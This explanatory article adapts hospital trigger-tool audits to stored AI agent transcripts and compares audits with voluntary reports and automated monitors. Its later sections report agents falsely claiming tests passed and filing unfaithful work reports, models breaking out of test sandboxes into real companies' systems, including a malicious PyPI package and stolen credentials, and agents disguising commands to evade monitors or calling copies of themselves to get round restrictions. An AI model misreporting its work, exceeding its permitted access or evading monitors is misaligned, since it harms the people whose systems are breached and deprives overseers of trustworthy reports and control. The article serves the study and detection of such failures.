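# Auditing AI agent transcripts with trigger tools to find unreported failures

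## What a trigger-based audit is

A trigger-based audit is a method for finding failures that nobody reported. Auditors draw a random sample of stored records, search each one for a fixed list of clues, called triggers, and read closely only where a trigger appears. A trigger tool consists of this list and the rules for sampling records, reading them and confirming what they contain. Hospitals developed the method to find harm that medical care had caused patients. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Each run leaves a stored record, called a transcript, so the same method could in principle work for agents.

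Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a payment form. The agent edits two files and reports that it fixed the bug and all tests pass, but it never ran the tests. The developer reads the message and accepts the change. No alert fires because nothing in the run looks dangerous. The transcript contains the claim about the tests but no command to run them, and nobody has a reason to read it.

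Failures this blatant seem to be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested fourteen agent configurations on eighteen small coding runs each and compared the closing messages with the command logs. It counted runs in which the agent said tests had passed without running any, hid a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Most configurations had no such run, though Google's Gemini CLI had five. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another study of coding agents, the agents ran some kind of test in 99.7% of runs.

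Reports can also differ from the work record in subtler ways. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written about their own work. In 37% of them, the work record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong copy of the project.

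### What a transcript holds, and how failures usually come to light

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the constraints, the tool settings and any standing instructions to the model. Execution is a loop. At each step the model writes text, often with a chain of reasoning, and usually calls a tool, and the result or error message feeds into the next step. The loop continues until it meets a stop condition, which can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps. The outputs are the final submission and, in a benchmark, its grading. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the agent worked out a bug fix or copied it from the project's history.

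Most known failures are found through voluntary reports, automated flags or people reading whole records. A voluntary report depends on someone noticing the failure and choosing to mention it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions but could count a failure only where the developer objected in the conversation. It missed failures where developers silently rejected the work or repaired it themselves. Voluntary reports also miss some kinds of failure more than others, because developers tend to complain when an agent oversteps its instructions but may just correct a small coding error.

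Public catalogues have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 disclosed events involving agents, and warns that the share with real harm reflects which events were collected, not the risk of deployment. *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy* (Sharek, 2012) mentions why hospital staff may not report events, including the time a report takes and the common perception that reporting leads to punishment.

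An automated flag is an alert from a system that is already running. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier AI companies use separate models, called monitors, to review transcripts and flag suspicious activity for people to examine. OpenAI checks its internal coding agents this way after each session ends, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. Such a system covers the misconduct its designers had in mind, so a monitor for security breaches may well miss a false statement about tests. Yang and colleagues gave a strong model the reports and the work records and asked it directly to find unfaithful claims, but it found only about 60% of them. The hospital counterpart of an automated flag is an indicator that a computer derives from billing codes, and it depends on how accurately clerks coded the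 stay.

Reading every record in full avoids both problems but takes too much work. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) call exhaustive chart review extremely labour-intensive, and an agent that works through thousands of steps can produce millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Full reading also finds only what is in the record. Trigger tools share that limit but need far less reading, and in hospitals they find far more harm than voluntary reports do.

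### From the Harvard study to the Global Trigger Tool

The idea of a trigger in a medical record goes back to a 1974 article by Hershel Jick. The review procedure comes more from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which measured how often medical care injured patients in New York State in 1984. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes a review in two stages. Trained nurses and records analysts first screened 30,195 randomly selected records against a list of 18 criteria, and 7,817 records met at least one. Physicians then read 7,743 of those, about a quarter of the sample, with two physicians reviewing each record independently. They identified 1,278 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical management and not by the underlying disease.

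At LDS Hospital in Utah, David Classen automated the first stage for drug injuries. Software searched the hospital's information system for signs of trouble, such as an order for an antidote or an abnormal laboratory value, and staff followed up the patients it flagged. Few hospitals could afford such software. In 1999 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, began developing a version in which people looked for the triggers by hand, at first only for adverse drug events. Versions for intensive care, surgery and childbirth followed, and in 2003 the Institute combined them into one tool for the whole hospital, the Global Trigger Tool.

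### The protocol

*IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes the procedure. The tool has 53 triggers in six modules. Reviewers apply the general care and medication modules to every record, and the surgical, intensive care, perinatal and emergency modules when they are relevant to the patient's stay.

Every two weeks the hospital draws ten records at random from its discharged adult patients, excluding psychiatric and rehabilitation cases. Each record must be closed, with the discharge summary and coding complete, and cover a stay of at least 24 hours. The patient must have left more than 30 days before the review so that reviewers can check for readmission within 30 days, which is a trigger.

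Two primary reviewers, usually experienced nurses or pharmacists, go through all ten records separately. They start with the discharge codes and discharge summary, move on to the medication record and laboratory results, and reach the nursing and physician notes near the end, rather than reading from front to back. They spend no more than 20 minutes on each record. In early trials, reviewers had drifted towards short, easy records, which biased the random sample. Applying the same limit to every record, whatever its size, removes the temptation to choose short ones. Reviewers miss some events in long records as a result, but Griffin and Resar accept this because the tool is meant to estimate a rate of harm, not to catch every case.

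The two reviewers then compare findings and agree on a common list. Cohen's kappa can measure how closely their initial findings matched, beyond what chance would produce. A single reviewer catches about 75% of the events, by the white paper's estimate. A physician reviews the agreed list, consulting the records only if something is unclear, and makes the final decision on whether each event counts and how severe it was.

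To count, an event must be an unintended physical injury to which medical care contributed, and it must have required extra monitoring, treatment or hospital time, or have ended in death. Reviewers do not ask whether anyone could have prevented it. They leave out, as far as possible, harm from care that staff failed to give. Each event receives a letter:

- E: temporary harm that required intervention
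- F: temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one
- G: permanent harm
- H: harm that required intervention to sustain life
- I: death

The letters begin at E because the Institute took them from an index of medication errors, where A to D stand for errors that did no harm.

The hospital expresses the result in three ways. Suppose ten records cover 50 days of hospital stay, and reviewers confirm four adverse events among three of the patients. That is 80 events per 1,000 patient days, the rate Griffin and Resar recommend for tracking harm over time. It is also 40 events per 100 admissions, which managers find easier to grasp. The third measure is the share of admissions with at least one event, here 30%. This percentage is the simplest to explain but the least sensitive to improvement, because a patient with two injuries counts once.

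### One record, from trigger to verdict

Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids, and its use is one of the medication triggers. For example, a reviewer might find a dose of naloxone in the medication record of a patient who had a hip operation the day before. The reviewer ticks the trigger on the worksheet and reads the notes and orders from around that hour. A nurse has written that the patient, who was on morphine for pain, became hard to wake and stopped breathing properly, and that staff gave naloxone and put the patient on a ventilator. The reviewer records an adverse event because the treatment unintentionally injured the patient, and assigns it to category H because the patient would probably have died without help within about an hour. The event enters the count if the second reviewer agrees and the physician confirms it.

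Now suppose the patient arrived by ambulance after deliberately taking an overdose. The medication record contains the same drug and the reviewer ticks the same box, but the harm did not come from medical care, so the reviewer dismisses the trigger and looks for others. If the reviewer happens to find an injury that no trigger pointed to, that injury also counts.

### Triggers and flags

A trigger therefore only points a reviewer to the part of a record worth reading, whereas an automated flag is already a finding, or at least an accusation. Triggers can be crude because a false one wastes only a few minutes of reading, while a false flag may interrupt a user or be counted as an incident. Hospitals can also revise their list of triggers without distorting their figures, because they count only confirmed events.

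For the coding agent, a trigger could be a success claim in a transcript with no test run. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* identifies both test runs and success claims with mechanical rules. An agent counts as having run tests if it called a test-running program such as pytest, or executed a Python script that checks results and writes no project file. It counts as having claimed success if one of its last three non-empty messages states success and the final message contains no hedge. A reader who opens a flagged transcript may find a false report. The reader may also dismiss the flag after finding that the agent ran the tests through a custom script that the rule does not cover.

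The same signal can serve a monitor or an audit, and the difference narrows further when people review flagged transcripts, as at OpenAI. The remaining difference is that a monitor produces a queue of suspicious cases, while an audit starts from a random sample. The failures an audit confirms therefore support an estimate of how often failures occur.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

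Three proportions describe how well a trigger, a flag or a whole review procedure performs. The example below uses invented counts of 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a failure.

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| No trigger fires | 10 | 850 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the method finds, in this case 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of failure-free records that it leaves unmarked, 850 of 950, or about 89%. Positive predictive value is the share of triggered records that contain a failure, 40 of 140, or about 29%. This last figure affects reviewers most, because it determines what share of the records they read contain no failure.

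Positive predictive value varies between triggers. Brown, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Trigger Tool Methodology Related to Adverse Drug Events*, measured 53% for naloxone, 70% for very low blood sugar and 35% for a blood test that shows dangerously slow clotting. It also falls as failures become rarer, even if the trigger stays the same. With 5 failures in 1,000 transcripts instead of 50, the trigger above would find 4 of them and fire on about 105 transcripts without a failure, so its positive predictive value would drop below 4%.

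Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the 10 failures in the second row, and nobody normally reads those transcripts. Brennan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89% for their screening stage. To get this figure, supervisors screened 1% of the records again with a blank form, so it measures how closely the screeners matched their supervisors. Injuries that the criteria could not detect would not have lowered it.

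Close reading in the second stage removes false alarms, which raises the audit's specificity but does little for its sensitivity. If the trigger fires on 80% of failures and reviewers recognise 90% of those they read, the audit finds 72% of failures, plus the few that a reviewer finds by chance.

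## What hospital trigger reviews find that reports and automated indicators miss

To measure what a trigger review adds, researchers have to run it on the same patients as the methods it might replace, as Classen and colleagues did at three large US teaching hospitals. They drew a random sample of 795 adults who were admitted in October 2004 and stayed more than 24 hours. One team of four primary reviewers and two physicians applied the Global Trigger Tool to every record. The researchers also checked each hospital's voluntary reporting system and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of billing-code measures from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

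All three hospitals had outside funding for safety research and had built special detection tools around their electronic records, so neglect is unlikely to explain what their reporting systems missed.

The three methods together found 393 adverse events, and a third of admissions involved at least one. Trigger reviewers found 354 events, the automated indicators 35 and staff reports 4. The "ten times" in the paper's title fits the ratio of trigger review findings to indicator findings. Trigger reviewers found almost 90 times as many events as staff reports did.

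| Severity | Trigger tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: temporary harm, needed intervention | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| F: temporary harm, caused or prolonged a hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| G: permanent harm | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| H: needed intervention to sustain life | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| I: death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

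### Did the methods find the same events?

The three columns add up to the total in every row, which is surprising because methods applied to the same patients should find some of the same events. The paper's main text gives no rule for counting an event that two methods found. Perhaps there were no such events, in which case the trigger reviewers missed 39 events, including half of the fatal ones. Perhaps the researchers credited each shared event to only one method, so at least one column is too low. Or they may have added the columns without removing duplicates, in which case there were fewer than 393 separate events.

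The paper's mortality figures are weak evidence of double counting. Of the patients with an adverse event, 2.36% died, or about six people, but the table lists eight fatal events. The difference could also arise because two events can contribute to one death, or because some patients may have died after leaving hospital.

Under any of these explanations, the trigger reviewers found at least 90% of the events that anyone found. If the researchers credited shared events to the trigger tool, the other two methods found more events than their columns show, though probably not many more. At the one hospital where the researchers checked every method against a fuller review, the indicators picked out only 5.8% of the harmed patients, and staff reports picked out none.

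### Temporary harm and deaths

According to the paper's abstract, the trigger tool found at least ten times more "confirmed, serious events" than the other methods. Of the tool's 354 events, 328 (93%) involved temporary harm, though 124 of these events put a patient in hospital or kept one there longer. Without the two temporary categories, the trigger tool found 26 events, the indicators 5 and staff reports 2. The tool's advantage over the indicators then falls from ten to one to about five to one, and it found no more deaths than the indicators did.

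Classen and colleagues concluded that neither reports nor indicators seemed better at detecting the more severe events, but their table makes this less certain. The indicators account for 10% of the mildest events and half of the eight deaths, though eight deaths are too few to be conclusive. If the lists really did not overlap, a hospital that replaced its indicators with trigger reviews would have missed four fatal events.

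Small samples also contain few cases of severe harm. At the rate in this study, a hospital that reads ten records every two weeks would come across two or three fatal events a year. The sample is large enough to estimate how often patients suffer common, moderate injuries, but it includes far too few deaths to show whether deaths from medical care are rising or falling.

### What a specificity of 100% means

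The fuller review took place at hospital A, a community-based teaching hospital in the western United States. A separate physician-led team read the sampled patients' complete hospital records, along with their billing data, administrative data and longer health histories. Classen and colleagues scored each method against this team's findings, by whether it correctly identified harmed and unharmed patients.

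| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

The Utah/Missouri classification also works from billing codes but uses many more of them. It caught nearly half of the harmed patients, but it also flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. The poor result for the Patient Safety Indicators therefore seems to come at least partly from their narrow choice of codes, not from automation itself.

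The trigger tool's sensitivity of 94.9% was calculated by patient, so someone with a drug reaction, an infection and a pressure ulcer counts as found even if the reviewers notice only the infection. Its sensitivity for individual events could therefore be lower.

The tool's perfect specificity applies to the whole procedure, including the physician's confirmation. A mistaken finding would lower the specificity only if the primary reviewers and the physician accepted it and the second team rejected it.

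The triggers alone are much less specific. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, Meng, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 triggers for harm from antifungal drugs and tested them on 480 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. At least one trigger fired for 316 patients, and reviewers confirmed an adverse drug event in 138 of them. Reviewers also found four harmed patients among the 164 for whom no trigger fired. The triggers had a sensitivity of 97.2% but a specificity of only 47.3%, because at least one fired for 178 of the 338 unharmed patients.

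If Meng and colleagues had scored their results after confirmation, none of the 178 false alarms would have counted. Specificity would have been 100% by construction, because the reviewers' own judgement was also the standard. At hospital A, a different team set the standard, so a perfect score was not automatic, but it was much easier to reach once a physician had thrown out the doubtful cases. Hospital A's specificity is good evidence that confirmed events are seldom false, but it does not measure how many records reviewers must read without finding an event.

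A second team reading the records also cannot discover harm that nobody wrote down. If a confused patient fell during the night and no nurse recorded it, both teams at hospital A would have classed the patient as unharmed, and the trigger tool's negative result would have counted as correct. Its 94.9% sensitivity therefore applies only to documented harm. Classen and colleagues accept that their counts are probably a minimum, and cite studies in which direct observation of care revealed more events than record review. Both teams could also make the same wrong judgement, such as blaming a symptom on the patient's illness when a drug had caused it, and their agreement would look like accuracy.

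Better tests seem scarce. Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues (2023), in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, cite a systematic review that found substantial agreement between reviewers but no study of the tool's validity. To test their own version, they planned to have two physicians read 90 charts in full without knowing what the trigger team had found. The physicians would still depend on what is in the charts.

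Another reason to want replications is that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement partly funded this comparison of its own tool, and every author had some affiliation with the institute.

### Replications in other hospitals

The cleanest comparison with voluntary reports comes from Linköping's university hospital in Sweden. For *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (2014), Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly selected records a month from 2009 to 2012. The same three nurses and two physicians did all the reviews. They found 271 adverse events, affecting 197 patients, in 960 records, then searched the hospital's reporting system for each event by its date, the patient's birth data or both. Staff had reported 17 of the 271 events, or 6.3%.

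Staff did use the reporting system, filing 24,834 reports during those four years, about one for every five admissions that qualified for the review. If the sample was typical, those admissions involved roughly 36,000 adverse events, of which staff reported about 2,300. By that estimate, about nine in ten reports concerned something other than adverse events. Many probably described risks and near misses, which the trigger tool does not count. Rutberg and colleagues regard capturing these as the strength of voluntary reporting.

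Rutberg and colleagues checked whether staff had reported the events their reviewers found, but not whether the reviewers had missed injuries that staff reported. The 6.3% is therefore the share of the reviewers' events that staff had reported, and the study does not show how many events the reviewers missed.

The gap is smaller in a Mayo Clinic study that Rutberg and colleagues cite. Trigger reviewers found adverse events in 27.7% of discharges, while providers reported them in 5% of patients.

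Meng and colleagues found a wider gap, but their comparison was less direct. Their reviewers found 214 adverse drug events in the sample of 480 patients. During the same two years, staff filed 35 reports, covering 33 of the 4,282 patients who had used antifungal drugs at the hospital. If the sample is representative, about 1,230 of those patients had an adverse drug event, and staff reported less than 3% of them.

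The reviewers also rated 193 of the 214 Guangzhou events as only "possibly" due to the drug, which means that disease or another drug could explain them too. None was life-threatening. A doctor who saw low potassium in a very ill patient taking several medicines might reasonably not have suspected the antifungal drug, let alone filed a report.

A recent Portuguese study has a more serious version of the same problem. Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025), in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, reviewed the records of 360 patients from four internal medicine wards. They counted 564 in-hospital adverse events, compared with 50 in the voluntary reporting system. But the 564 include 84 uses of physical restraints and 81 readmissions within 30 days. Both are among the tool's triggers, and neither is necessarily an injury. Without them the count is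 399, and the ratio falls from 11:1 to 8:1. Pierdevara and colleagues also do not show which of the 50 reports matched events the reviewers found.

Across a wider set of studies, voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the events that trigger reviews find, according to Kannukene and colleagues' summary of a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues. Rates of harm vary widely between studies, partly because researchers count different things, so no single percentage will hold everywhere. The Swedish 6.3% deserves the most weight because it comes from looking up each event individually.

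### Why the inspector general's figure is higher

A US government figure seems to contradict all of this. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report from the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that hospitals' own systems had failed to capture about half of the harm done to Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older. This would mean that hospitals know about far more than 4% or 6% of events.

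*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo by the deputy inspector general (Maxwell, 2025), explains that reviewers first identified 299 harm events in the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured each event and received answers about 266. Hospitals had captured 94 of these, or 35%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, they had missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%. The true share of missed events could therefore be anywhere between 49% and 65%.

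This result differs from those of the hospital studies mainly because of what counted as "captured". An event counted if it appeared in any of a hospital's incident reporting or surveillance systems, even if no staff member reported it. These systems include manual reviews of medical records and automated alerts that identify harm in real time (BenefitsPRO, 2025). According to Fierce Healthcare, record review accounted for 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring for 40%.

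If hospitals named one route for each event, only about 6% of the captured events came from staff reports or any other remaining route. That is roughly six events, or 2% of all 266. The number would be higher if some events were found in more than one way, but it is of the same order as the shares in the hospital studies. More than half of the events hospitals captured were found by people reading records, as in a trigger review.

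Two other differences make the figures hard to compare. HHS OIG counts the failure to provide needed care as harm, while the Global Trigger Tool mostly excludes it. HHS OIG also relied on what hospitals told it in 2023 about events from 2018, whereas Rutberg and colleagues searched the reporting system themselves.

The same caution applies to the apparent progress since the office's earlier study. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm events. Maxwell reads the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% as improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, but the earlier figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the later one also covers other kinds of surveillance.

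Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, Fierce Healthcare reports, and they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. In the 2012 study, hospital staff had voluntarily reported none of the "never events" that the inspectors identified, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US health research agency. Never events are those that should not happen under any circumstances, such as a death from a blood transfusion.

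Hospitals also did not do much with the events they captured. The inspectors had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

### Why staff do not report

Events are most often missed because staff do not consider them harm, which was the reason for 46% of missed events in the 2025 study. Inspectors quoted by TechTarget said staff saw these events as part of normal care, "such as known complications and side effects from treatment". For another 20%, staff could not distinguish the event from the patient's underlying disease. For 16% (18% in Fierce Healthcare's account), recording that kind of event was not standard practice. Only 8% were events that staff said their systems should have captured.

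The 2012 study supports the same conclusion. Staff did not consider about 61% of all harm events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases, according to Health Data Management's *Survey*, a trade-press summary.

A nurse or doctor could easily regard a complication as bad luck. Rutberg and colleagues classed 71% of their events as preventable, but most of those were close calls, with 56% of all events falling in the category just above the halfway mark. Kennerly and colleagues judged only 12.5% of the events that arose in hospital to be preventable or probably preventable, and another 59% possibly preventable. Someone who reports only clear mistakes would leave out most of these events, while a trigger reviewer counts them whether or not they were preventable.

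Staff can also get the cause or timing wrong. Maxwell describes a hospital that did not report an intestinal infection to the national tracking system because staff believed the patient already had it on arrival. The inspectors' physicians concluded that it developed more than three days after admission, which made it a hospital infection.

Other explanations concern staff who recognise harm and still do not report it. Sharek mentions lack of time and fear of punishment, and Pierdevara and colleagues add weak support from leaders and a lack of useful feedback after a report. They take these reasons from earlier research and did not measure them in their own hospital. The inspectors' surveys are also a poor way to detect fear of punishment, because the hospitals themselves supplied the answers, in 2023 about events from 2018. The surveys could therefore understate how common such fear is.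 Even so, in both studies staff had not seen most of the missed events as harm or as reportable, and a promise not to punish anyone would do little to get those events reported.

Legal duties to report do not reliably get events reported either. Of the 94 events that hospitals had captured, 15 fell under federal or state reporting requirements, and hospitals had reported only five of those. Maxwell's memo describes a patient who arrived with sepsis and abdominal pain and waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The inspectors' physicians attributed the patient's death to the delay. The hospital's systems had captured the event, but staff could not confirm to the inspectors that anyone had reported it to the state.

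## What reviews of AI transcripts have found that nobody reported

The closest AI counterpart to a hospital trigger review is a search of its own test records by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then looked for similar episodes in 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have had internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations across six runs.

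All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000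 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Nobody had reported any of this to Anthropic. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, which protected other users of the registry but did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

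Anthropic had run these tests without the safeguards it attaches to released models, so the incidents do not show that its usual automated flags fail. Anthropic later tried several safeguards on the transcripts. The cybersecurity classifiers of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. But a new monitor that checks a model's written reasoning after the run would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

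### Searching 481 million transcripts

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that the July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of subagents (agents that are assigned part of a task by another agent).

The first stage of the review selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

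| | July review | Wider scan |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | about 481 million |
| Transcripts selected by the first screen | not applicable | 9.2 million |
| Incidents found | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Runs with an incident, as a share of transcripts searched | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |

The positive predictive value of the first screen was therefore 7 in 9.2 million, or about one in 1.3 million. By comparison, a naloxone order indicated real harm about half the time in the hospital study by Brown and colleagues. The calculation counts each run as one transcript, which may not be exact because the collection includes subagent logs, but a small correction would barely change the result.

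The figure is low partly because internet access is a very weak clue, since many agents have good reasons to go online. It is also low because only serious incidents counted as hits. A reviewer who also counted false reports and reckless commands would probably have found many more failures in the same 9.2 million transcripts. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty set-up and later judged the models' conduct misaligned. That change does not affect the figure, which includes break-ins whatever their cause.

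Even so, if the screen missed no incidents, they were about 52 times as common in the transcripts it flagged as in the full collection. Human reviewers could not have read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. At the hospital tool's limit of 20 minutes a record, that would take about three million hours, or 1,500 people working full-time for a year. A model reviewer makes it possible to use triggers that flag too many records for a hospital's reviewers to read.

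Choosing which transcripts to review made an even bigger difference. Incidents were about 2,900 times as common in the July set as in the wider collection because the July set consisted of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access.

Finding all four known incidents again is only mild evidence that the wider scan was thorough. A scan that catches half of all such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since earlier searches had already found them.

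The incidents all happened in test runs whose instructions told the model to break into something, not in customers' use of Claude. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, so the scan's rates should not be applied to deployed agents. The scan does show that serious failures can go unnoticed in stored transcripts. It searched a whole collection for one type of failure, whereas a hospital audit with a trigger tool takes a random sample and looks for many types.

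### How long failures went unnoticed

The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July report dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, reports that Google's Gemini model similarly broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during tests also run by Irregular. The model got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. It stopped each time after recognising that it had reached a real company.

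Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about four months after they happened. Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July. If Google first learned of the break-ins from that notice, they went unnoticed for two to three months, but Google may have spotted them earlier.

Anthropic's review may have helped uncover the Google incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular attributes the Gemini incidents to the same security problems. If the review did help, one company's search of its own transcripts exposed failures at another, which a hospital's internal trigger review would rarely do.

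A longer list of incidents gives less information about who noticed them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled the list for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026. It obtained the cases from three places:

- 18 came from its own tests of models' capabilities. METR picked the most interesting ones after a quick review of cheating by the models, which had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.
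- 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied three.
- 2 came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. But METR's categories record where it obtained each case, not how anyone first noticed it. An incident in a system card could have been discovered through an employee's complaint, an automated alert or a researcher reading transcripts. The list is therefore good evidence that agents do such things, but it is little help in estimating how often reports and flags miss them.

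None of the agents on the list took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their transcripts. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from how METR collected the cases. If an agent had wiped its record, METR and the companies would have struggled to find the incident. METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

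### Does catching every reported case show that a monitor works?

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covers real work and can be compared more directly with voluntary reports. In March 2026 the company described a system in which a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' tool calls and written reasoning. The rest comes mainly from custom or local set-ups, so the system would not review a failure there.

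Over tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, at most one for every 10,000 runs. It flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. The misbehaviour it found included agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sabotage or scheming.

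So the monitor did better than voluntary reporting, as trigger reviews do in hospitals. But one reader of the announcement objected that employee reports are easy to beat, and asked how OpenAI was testing the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who had presented the work replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor should detect the planning because current models do not seem able to control what they write in their reasoning. The researcher added that testing the monitor with models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority.

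The reply is reasonable for a model that plans to deceive its monitor, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's PyPI case. The monitor in that case read the agent's reasoning and accepted its mistaken claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. A monitor can therefore miss a serious failure by accepting an agent's account of events, even if the agent never planned to evade it.

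The objection also applies to failures that involve no evasion. Employees report what they notice, and those conspicuous cases are likely to be easy for a monitor to catch too. In Linköping, staff reported only 6.3% of the adverse events that reviewers found. If OpenAI's employees report a similarly small share of agent failures, a monitor could catch every case they report and still miss most of the others. The perfect score would be more convincing if employees had reported many different kinds of failures, with many cases of each.

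OpenAI has also tested newer safeguards for long-running agents on a small set of internal environments where a model had previously misbehaved. With these safeguards, it caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and judged all those it missed to be low-severity. This test is more demanding than matching employee reports because the earlier safeguards had let some of these actions through, but it still starts from misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

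### Failures that users do not mention

No safety team reads most AI users' transcripts, so users' own reactions may be the only sign that something went wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users give such a sign. They randomly sampled 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT transcripts, after removing immediate refusals and material such as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

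A failure was "invisible" if the user did not react to it, for example by correcting the AI, complaining or repeating the request. Of the 62,557 conversations with a failure, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. A system looking for overt signs of trouble would therefore flag 21% of these conversations. Potts and Sudhof conclude that it would catch just 12% of failures, but that figure leaves out the conversations with both kinds.

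A more serious problem with the 79% figure is that users sent only one message in 63% of the sampled conversations. These users never replied to the answer, so almost any failure in their conversations is invisible by definition. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. This figure is better for judging how often users let a failure pass, because these users wrote again and could have objected.

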